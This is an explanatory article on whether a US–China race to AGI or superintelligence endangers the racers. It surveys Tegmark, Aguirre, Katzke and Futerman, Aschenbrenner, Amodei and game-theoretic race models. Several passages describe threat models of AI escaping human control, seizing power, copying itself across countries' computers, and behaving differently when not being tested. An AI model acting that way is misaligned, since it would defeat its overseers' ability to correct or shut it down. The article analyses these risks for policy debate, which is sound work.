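# The argument that racing to AGI undermines the national security of the racers

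## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Several large technology companies say they aim to build it, and a belief has spread in the United States that the country is racing China to AGI and that the winner could permanently dominate the loser. A handful of physicists, philosophers and writers on international politics argue that such a race would leave both countries less safe than if neither raced. They claim that each country has selfish reasons to give up AGI, or at least its more powerful successors, so long as the other does the same.

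Refusing a powerful weapon usually makes a state weaker, but racing to build AGI could undermine a state's security if the state could not control it. Most of the dispute is about whether states could control AGI.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. The one above is close to the definition in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which notes that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. *The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2024), defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a higher bar in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His "full" AGI does roughly every human intellectual task at or beyond expert level and without supervision, which no single person can do. He considers the better chatbots of 2024 a weak form of AGI and does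 not want to ban them.

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

AGI matters to the argument mainly because it could lead to superintelligence. Aguirre grants that expert-level general systems might be manageable, though disruptive, since the world already copes with many highly capable people. But he doubts that AI would stay at that level, because a system as good as the best engineers could design its own successor, and competition would push its owners to let it. Someone who expects progress to stall around the human level could therefore accept the argument about superintelligence but reject it for AGI.

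Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. It can begin without a revolt. Aguirre imagines a military commander who has an AI adviser, as does the enemy. The adviser gives good advice so consistently that the commander's job comes to consist of clicking "yes, go ahead".

In this debate, a race is a competition in which each state tries to build AGI or superintelligence before its rival. Competing to sell AI services or to put better software in drones does not count as racing. National security is a state's safety from threats to its survival, territory and political order. The definition includes political order because part of the argument is that a country could beat its rival and lose its own constitution in the process.

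### The premises

None of the proponents sets the argument out in exactly these words, but it comes to this:

1. AGI or superintelligence built soon would quite possibly escape its builders' control.
2. For the state that built it, losing control would be at least as bad as a rival's victory.
3. Racing makes loss of control more likely, and it adds the dangers of war with the rival and tyranny at home.
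4. Each state therefore prefers that neither builds such a system.
5. Each state can check well enough whether the other is complying with an agreement not to build it.

The conclusion is that mutual restraint serves each state's own interest.

Aguirre supports premise 2 by pointing out that if humanity loses control to machines, the United States government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China.

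Premise 4 does not quite follow from the first three. A government that cared more about ruling the world than about surviving could accept all three and still want to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) closes this gap by assuming defensive realism, the theory that states seek above all to survive and do not expand for the sake of expanding. The paper does not defend the theory. The assumption is fair against the paper's chosen opponents, who say America must build superintelligence to keep an adversary from getting there first, not to conquer anyone. It would be less fair against a government whose main aim was to dominate others.

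Premise 5 matters because a state can believe the other four and race anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and thinks that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead and that this will end in a loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. It considers those two outcomes equally bad. A government that reasons this way will build, because it sees holding back as the greater risk.

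If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% in this example, the same government would not build, even though its fears and goodwill are unchanged. On these figures, inspections only need to bring the chance below 10%, so they don't have to be perfect. The example leaves out the risk of war, which counts against building, and the benefits of a system that stays under control, which count in favour.

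### How the argument developed

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, published "AI is not an arms race" in *Time* in May 2023, and Rendall and colleagues cite it as a forerunner. Aguirre published the first version of his essay *Close the Gates* the same year and rewrote it in March 2025. He argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, and that governments feel they must race because they assume the state that develops AGI will control it. He wants the United States and China to decide independently against superintelligence, then sign an agreement that enforces the decision by limiting computing power.

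Tegmark's October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* responds to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, use it to win military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. Tegmark argues that this would be a "suicide race", which he uses to mean a race that ruins both countries as soon as one of them finishes. The winner of an ordinary arms race at least comes out ahead of the other side.

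A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the proposal a growing threat to national security and accused the commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. The accusation goes too far. It relies on leading experts agreeing that nobody can predict or control such a system, but within weeks Katzke and Futerman, who also oppose the race, wrote that experts are divided on how hard control would be. If they are divided, the commission was overconfident, which is a lesser charge than fraud.

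*The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024) argues that to win a race to superintelligence, a state would have to finish the project without provoking an attack, then keep control of the result, then stop the few people in charge of it from overturning the state's own political system. Katzke and Futerman (2025) restated the argument for general readers that April in a shorter piece, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. They write that the assumptions that favour a race also make it self-defeating.

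In the newest statement of the argument, from October 2026, Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: a rival could overtake the state that started it, it could trigger a war, and humanity could lose control of the technology. They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and they worry that American talk of a race will persuade it to start. They write that both powers have a "vital interest" in averting one. They accept premise 4, but they disagree with earlier writers about premise 5 and are lukewarm about the treaty that those writers derive from premise 4. They doubt that states would accept the necessary monitoring, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research and in each country publishing whatever it learns about keeping AI under control.

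### Two ways of arguing for it

Tegmark and Aguirre argue directly. They assert that AGI or superintelligence, if anyone builds it on the present path, will probably be uncontrollable.

Tegmark's main reason in *The Hopium Wars* is that researchers are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it. Engineers built flying machines before they could build a mechanical bird, and he says it has likewise proved easier to build a thinking machine than to understand a brain. In his view, most current safety training teaches a model not to say bad things but doesn't determine its goals. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and he does not believe companies that claim to have a secret one. He argues that a company with such a plan ought to share it, because if it lost the race, it would be better off with the winner's AI under control. This inference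 is weaker than it looks, because a company may expect to win, or may have partly effective methods that it wants to sell.

Aguirre goes further, comparing a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. Chief executives do run companies far too complicated for them to follow in detail, and Aguirre responds to this objection by asking what would happen if everybody else in the company worked a hundred times faster than the boss. He says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than real mathematics, and that a system built by quite different methods might one day have provable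 safety properties. The direct argument depends on premise 1, so a reader who thinks control is a hard but ordinary engineering problem has no reason to go on to premise 2.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, is an internal critique of the case for racing. It grants its opponents' assumptions and argues that they imply racing endangers the racer. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that not even a nuclear-armed rival could resist it. The second is that states are rational and know this. If both hold, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is complete. A system that can defeat every army on Earth would also be a mortal danger to the country that made it if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overpower the courts and the legislature at home as easily as a foreign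 enemy.

The paper says it takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It claims only that the danger is greater if the racers are right about military advantage than if they are wrong, since a decisive lead probably requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. But its summary of that passage says that the probability "is high", when the argument shows only that it is higher than it would otherwise be, and it could still be low.

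This argument presents advocates of racing with a dilemma. If superintelligence would be decisive, the race is dangerous for the reasons just given, and if it would not be, there is less need to be first. Advocates can answer that a lead would be very valuable without being decisive. Katzke and Futerman reply that in that case the gains from AI would come gradually and spread across borders, so a country could stay competitive without leading at the frontier. This reply is a forecast about economics and diffusion, which an advocate of racing can reject without contradiction.

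Rendall and colleagues make an argument that is closer to the direct one but requires less certainty. They accept that loss of control is not inevitable and that its likelihood is disputed, but argue that the stakes are so high that even someone who thinks the warnings are probably wrong would be foolish to ignore them.

### Arguments that resemble it

Some people oppose building superintelligence because of what it could do to humanity. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman quote him to say that their argument does not depend on his view. The government in their example risks everyone's survival to protect itself, and is right to do so by its own standards until it can trust its rival. Aguirre and Tegmark also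 often appeal to humanity's interest, but Tegmark says at the start of *The Hopium Wars* that racing is against American interests whatever one's ethical preferences.

Others object that the United States might lose the race, the first of three dangers that Rendall and colleagues list. Unlike the other two, this danger would disappear if the United States were sure of winning, and it could equally be a reason to race faster. The argument in premises 1 to 5 is supposed to work even for a state that is certain to come first.

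The argument is compatible with competing over AI in general. Tegmark wants the United States to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which is controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. He counts today's military AI as tool AI. Katzke and Futerman say the United States can pursue a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence.

The kind of AI matters a great deal to the argument. Suppose two governments promised not to use AI to help their forces choose targets. Targeting software is hard to tell apart from civilian software, so an inspector who wanted to be sure would have to look inside the other side's weapons, and would learn much more than whether it was keeping its promise. Each government might well prefer an arms race to such inspections. Premises 1 and 2 also fail in this case, because a targeting program that goes wrong may kill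 the wrong people but does not take over the state that bought it.

In the other treaty, they promise not to build a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that building one would require the very largest data centres, which a rival can detect from outside the country, and that inspections would expose fewer secrets because no army or economy depends on a superintelligence yet. The contrast holds as long as superintelligence requires that much hardware. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make such a project harder to distinguish from ordinary AI work.

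## The case for getting there first

Most people who want the United States to race to superintelligence agree that the technology would be dangerous, but they think it would be far more dangerous if China's government had it first. They see a large American lead as the best protection against a hostile or careless winner. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of this case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, especially in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October, with the plan for a coalition of democracies that Tegmark attacked. Both men have a financial interest in AI: Amodei runs Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The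 New Atlantis.

### The steps

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human. He thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade if they worked on weapons. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

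Amodei has come to a similar view. He uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) suggested that a country with powerful AI facing a country three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

Neither thinks the United States can prevent such systems by declining to build them. Aschenbrenner predicts that China will make an extraordinary effort to build AGI once the Communist Party grasps what it would do for the Party's power. He argues that China can already make adequate chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States, and could steal whatever algorithms it lacks. He accepts that Beijing might be incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to the Party and stifle it with regulation,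 but he wouldn't count on either.

He then argues that an authoritarian winner would be intolerable, because its rule might never end. A dictator whose soldiers and police were obedient robots would not have to worry about coups and uprisings, as past dictators did. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't claim to know the right values, which is why he wants a political system that can correct its mistakes. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power. It adds that a balance of power would not remove the danger, since several equally matched autocracies could each repress their own people.

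Aschenbrenner ends his argument by answering people who say that racing is reckless. He agrees that a close race would be terrible, and says that a narrow American win would probably be a pyrrhic victory. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it can use part of that time for safety measures that a two-month lead would not allow. It might pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, or divert much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI act as its makers intend.

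He calls a treaty signed before the race is decided "fanciful". The arms control of the 1980s was stable, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheat could gain everything through breakout, a dash to a forbidden capability. He would therefore offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

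Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed, one that does not depend on beating anyone. In her contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, she argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which no state knows how close its rivals are to AGI. In her view, a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. But races tend to make participants secretive, so a race may not be able to be both fast and transparent.

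### What the two have done since

Amodei has moved partway towards the critics of racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that companies must slow down. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

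Amodei has not given up the race with China. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He wants Washington to work with Beijing on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both are possible if the chip controls slow China more than the United States slows itself, so his plan depends heavily on how well the controls work.

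In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach judges that Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security as the stakes became clear, but it has loosened export controls and allowed commercial deals that he would not have predicted. This matters to his argument because he thought the United States would give away its lead unless it changed its 2024 course.

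### Whether a lead could be decisive

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. President Trump's version is that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). For that to be true, the leader's AI would have to get far ahead before rivals could copy it, and it would have to be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. A great advantage in conventional war would not be enough, because a losing state could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

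In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether there will be such a leap. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Race advocates seem to assume that reaching some level gives a state power over everyone one level below, but a state might instead need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at 15. They cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. A follower can also learn from the leader's products, for example by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

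Advocates can answer that self-improving AI would change this pattern. A slightly better system would find better algorithms and so produce a still better system, and a gap of a few months could grow into a gap of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen if the improvements don't themselves run into diminishing returns, but nobody knows whether they would. The speed-up that Amodei describes makes the idea more credible than it was in 2024. But he describes it as happening across the industry, and a speed-up shared by several companies does not put one of them far ahead.

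A lead is also hard to keep if others can steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, on which a company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers place the AI companies at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix would raise them to 4 or 5 within months. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and had the skill and computers to use them could gain much of what the leader had spent years building. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that it was trivial for China to infiltrate the American laboratories.

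In 2026, a large lead in computing power has not guaranteed a large lead in AI. Anthropic's May 2026 paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and urges democracies to protect their large lead in it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis in the paper projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Chinese laboratories have nevertheless stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, and so recommends tighter controls. If it is right about the causes, the laboratories have more computing power than the 4% figure suggests, and better enforcement might open a gap. At present China is nowhere near three years behind, the gap in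 Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen.

Even a large lead in AI models may take a long time to become a lead in weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied the history of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, find uses throughout an economy. They think it unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. The benefits of such technologies arrive slowly, as factories, offices and armies reorganise around them, and military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly criticises Amodei for treating models as decisive and neglecting manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances.

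Aschenbrenner replies that electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign the factories, whereas in his scenario AI would do the redesigning and robots the building. He expects economic growth of tens of percent a year, followed by billions of drones, though he grants that unknown frictions could slow this down. Robotics has progressed more slowly than language models, and until robots can build robots, the speed of AI thinking alone will not determine how fast a country can manufacture drones.

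### Nuclear deterrence

Even if the leap happens, the leader still has to deal with a rival's nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have in 1991. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome them. Better sensors would find mobile launchers and the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage them, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Amodei worries about cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches and about AI manipulating the people who operate nuclear weapons.

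The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. The attacker would have to find and destroy everything at once, in an enormously complex operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. The defender could cheaply spoil the attack by deploying decoys, moving its weapons at random, keeping its command systems off any network, or finding other ways to deliver a warhead. So even a state with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or subvert whole societies.

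One of Aschenbrenner's examples supports Fearon's argument. He cites the Iranian attack on Israel in which, by his figures, the defenders intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. The same defence against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through, which could destroy three cities. No government would call a war with those expected losses an easy victory.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that, in a very fast intelligence explosion, a lead of only months might be enough. The leading country would not have time to build millions of drones, so it would rely on hacking, smaller drone swarms that threatened the lives of enemy leaders, and new bioweapons. This seems harder to believe than his slower scenario. Disconnected command systems are meant to defeat hacking, and killing or frightening a country's leaders would not destroy its submarines.

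Fearon can list countermeasures to the methods people have thought of, but a superintelligence might find others, and a state far behind would not know what to guard against. Amodei argues that a country might also fall to AI propaganda and surveillance without any single moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He concedes that deterrence may hold, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

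That is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain danger, but anyone who accepts it here should also accept it for loss of control, as Rendall and colleagues do. Racing is also not the only sensible response to a threat to deterrence. A government that feared for its submarines could invest in decoys and better-isolated command systems, which would be useful whoever built superintelligence first.

### What the winner does next

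The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, grants that the United States would probably reach AGI first, perhaps a year or two before China, and asks what it would do then. China would see that AGI was possible, learn much about how to build it, and start its own emergency programme. The United States could launch a huge hacking campaign against that programme, seek international approval to bomb it, sell or give China the technology, or enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern asks race advocates to say which of these they favour and why they expect a government to carry it out. He doesn't accept "ask the AGI" as an answer, because the AGI might only recommend an option the government had already refused.

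He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and once it had succeeded, other countries were bound to want their own. Bombing Moscow at once, as John von Neumann advised, might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it.

Aschenbrenner's answer is a deal that the United States would offer China once an American victory was certain. It is better than anything on Gwern's list, but it requires China to accept a promise of non-interference from a state that could break it at any time. China would also have to recognize that it was beaten while it could still do something about it, which is when sabotage would look most attractive. Aschenbrenner presents the deal as a repeat of nuclear non-proliferation, which he credits to American leadership. But the American nuclear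 monopoly ended in 1949, and the United States negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty with a Soviet Union that had its own large arsenal. The treaty is therefore a precedent for two armed rivals agreeing to keep others out, rather than for a winner dictating terms to a loser.

Amodei would use a lead differently. His coalition would share chips and the benefits of AI among its members and deny chips to its adversaries, in the hope that more and more countries would find it worth joining. This plan would use the lead over many years, but if Gwern's estimate is right, the lead would last only one or two.

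### The costs of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing would be a mistake even if the advantage were decisive. They reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it when rivals do not gives a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and someone else is racing or soon will be. They begin by granting all four for the sake of argument.

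They then list five ways in which AGI could lead to catastrophe:

- AGI with the wrong goals could seize power.
- People could seize power with AGI that obeyed them.
- A rival could start a war to prevent either of these.
- Rapid change could weaken institutions until they collapsed.
- People might hand over one decision after another until they no longer ran their own societies.

Advocates of racing tend to rely on alignment research, but it directly addresses only the first of these dangers. The others require laws, treaties and public debate, which take time and openness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also fear that AI will make nuclear weapons easier to find and shorten the time leaders have to make decisions. AI might do this without making a disarming strike possible, which would leave nuclear-armed states more frightened but no more able to win.

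Critics of racing add that it weakens safety research. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems. Race advocates reply that researchers learn most from the most capable systems and that AI will soon do much of the research, so a slowdown would delay safety work as well. Amodei's change of mind counts against this reply, because he thinks current models are now good enough to learn a great deal from and wants more time to do it.

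Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute with invented payoffs, of which only the order matters. Race advocates see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Outcome for a state | Value according to race advocates | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
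| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

The correction makes a mutual race look worse, but it does not give either state a reason to stop. A state still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing when its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 by racing when its rival races. Two further changes to the payoffs might give it a reason. The paper defines racing as putting speed ahead of safety, so some of the five dangers should also reduce the value of racing alone. If that value fell below 3, each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. The paper also mentions that human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival, but leaves this out of the payoffs. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, a state would do better to hold back even when its rival raced.

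A race advocate's best answer is that holding back alone would achieve little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that most of the dangers exist even if only the rival races. They respond that it is implausible to treat a Chinese race as certain, and that American conduct affects whether there will be one. Writing in 2025, they did not think a race to AGI was under way. Aschenbrenner planned for a Chinese effort that he admitted had not begun. If the American programme persuades Beijing to begin, his forecast will have been partly self-fulfilling.

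He could also say that their definition of racing does not fit him. They define it as acting mainly to speed up one's own AI and get to AGI first, and he wants a lead so that he has room to slow down. A government that used its lead to slow down would avoid part of their objection. But it would first have to gain the lead by racing, and then decide to slow down while its intelligence services were reporting on the rival's progress.

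### If no advantage is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finishing line, which is why nobody talks about a GDP race. If superintelligence doesn't give a decisive advantage, AI development has no finishing line either. The state that comes second may be poorer and weaker for a while, but the leader can't dominate it, particularly if it works with other states, and it may catch up. A state in that position would still have good reason to want capable AI, but much less reason to take a serious risk of losing control to get it a year earlier.

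Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties would also weaken. He thinks breakout would wreck any agreement because a party that cheats could win everything in a few months. If a short lead is worth only a modest economic or military gain, the cheating party has less to win and the other has time to respond.

Several of the dangers of racing would also shrink, which would weaken the case against it. A state that trusts its nuclear deterrent has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres. An AI that escaped control would find it harder to take over the world if it could not defeat a nuclear-armed country's forces. Katzke and Futerman's argument would be weakened most, because it derives the dangers from the racers' own belief that AGI would give them a decisive advantage.

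The other dangers depend less on that belief. Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion, but they do not protect its citizens from a government that has bought an obedient robot police force. They are also of little use against an AI system that has copied itself onto computers in many countries, including the one that owns the missiles. Tegmark and Aguirre's argument is about whether people could control such a system, which would not need to win a war between states to escape human control.

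Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon may be right about submarines and decoys, but that lowers the risk of war only if the governments in Washington and Beijing agree with him.

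## How a race raises the chance of losing control

Premise 3 is that racing makes loss of control more likely, because safety work slows development. It takes researchers, computing power and time to test a system, find out why it misbehaves and build ways to correct it. A developer that does less of this work can finish sooner, so even a careful developer has a reason to skimp if it expects its rivals to.

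Rendall and colleagues add that racers keep secrets, which stifles public debate and makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety. They also warn of the "unilateralist's curse". If ten laboratories each estimate how dangerous a system would be and only one decides to build it, that one is the most likely to have underestimated the danger. The curse would exist without a race, but a race gives the other nine a reason to build the system too. A 2020 survey they cite counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people running several of them dismissed safety concerns.

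### Two hostile teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

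A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff depends on the team's enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The American government in Katzke and Futerman's example has enmity 1, since it considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad.

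The simplest case has two teams with enmity 1. Each knows its own capability but not the other's, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing only its own choice, each team sets its safety at half its capability.

To see why, suppose the rival follows that rule. Its score is then half its capability, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. A team with capability *x* and safety *s* scores *x* − *s*, so it beats the rival with probability 2(*x* − *s*). If the team wins, its AI works with probability *s*. The team gets nothing if it loses or its AI fails, so its expected payoff is 2*s*(*x* − *s*), which is largest when *s* is half of *x*.

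A team with capability 0.6, for example, would be certain to win if it cut its safety level to 0.1, but its AI would then fail nine times in ten. At a safety level of 0.5, its AI would fail only half the time, but the team would win only one race in five. Either choice gives the team an expected payoff of 0.1. Its best choice is a safety level of 0.3, which gives an expected payoff of 0.18.

The more capable team always wins under this rule. When two teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher one averages two thirds, so the winner's safety level averages one third and its AI fails two times in three. The paper's general formula gives the same failure rate.

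In the model, cutting corners on safety doesn't affect which team wins. If both teams chose total safety, the more capable one would still come first, and there would be no disaster. Before learning its capability, each team can expect a payoff of 1/2 if both are fully cautious, but only 1/6 from the race. Mutual caution doesn't last because a team that expects its rival to be cautious can usually gain by cutting safety a little.

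### Skill, enmity and numbers

The chance of disaster depends heavily on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, each team still sets its safety at half its capability, but the winner's capability averages four thirds. Its safety therefore averages two thirds, and its AI fails only one time in three. Teams differ more in skill, so cutting corners is less likely to make up the difference. When skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

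Enmity between teams also raises the risk. Halving it in the first case reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to about 56%. Having five hostile teams instead of two raises the chance from 67% to 83%. When skill matters a great deal, however, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be an unskilled team, which would be most tempted to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues want rivals to build trust, share discoveries and merge their projects. A government that forced its companies into one national project would leave fewer teams, but it would probably increase the enmity between them.

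The paper does not cover enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who felt this way about losing an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Even a government with enmity 1 would tolerate that risk if it thought its rival had an even greater chance of succeeding or causing a disaster.

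These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that any team willing to go slowly can be completely safe, so racing causes every disaster in it. If Aguirre is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, a careful team will fail too, and racing will only make the failure happen sooner. If control is easy, skimping on safety will do little harm. Racing therefore matters most if control is difficult but possible given enough time.

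Safety work does not always slow a developer down, although the model also assumes that it does. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, so competition encourages the research that makes it reliable. The trade-off is sharper for precautions that customers never notice, such as an extra month spent checking whether a system behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

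### What rivals know about each other

More information would presumably help rivals avoid a reckless race. In this model it often makes things worse. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with enmity 1:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
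| Both capabilities | 2/3 | 5/12 |

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the hostile leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. If it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it. A leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore builds an AI with a 90% chance of failing. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety works in the model only for a leader that is far ahead.

In the model, a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know both capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now publish test scores for each new AI system, so that ignorance has largely gone.

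*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that luck changes this result. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but in the 2023 model a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a number called decisiveness. Suppose two states have equal scores, and one then raises its safety from 0.5 to 1, which lowers its score by half a point. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 38% if decisiveness is 1, and to less than 1% if decisiveness is 10.

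One study finds that information about a rival has two opposing effects. Two states may discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions to win. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own.

The atomic bomb shows how the first effect might have worked. Edward Teller was so worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere that he privately asked the American government to delay for more calculations. The government pressed on, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

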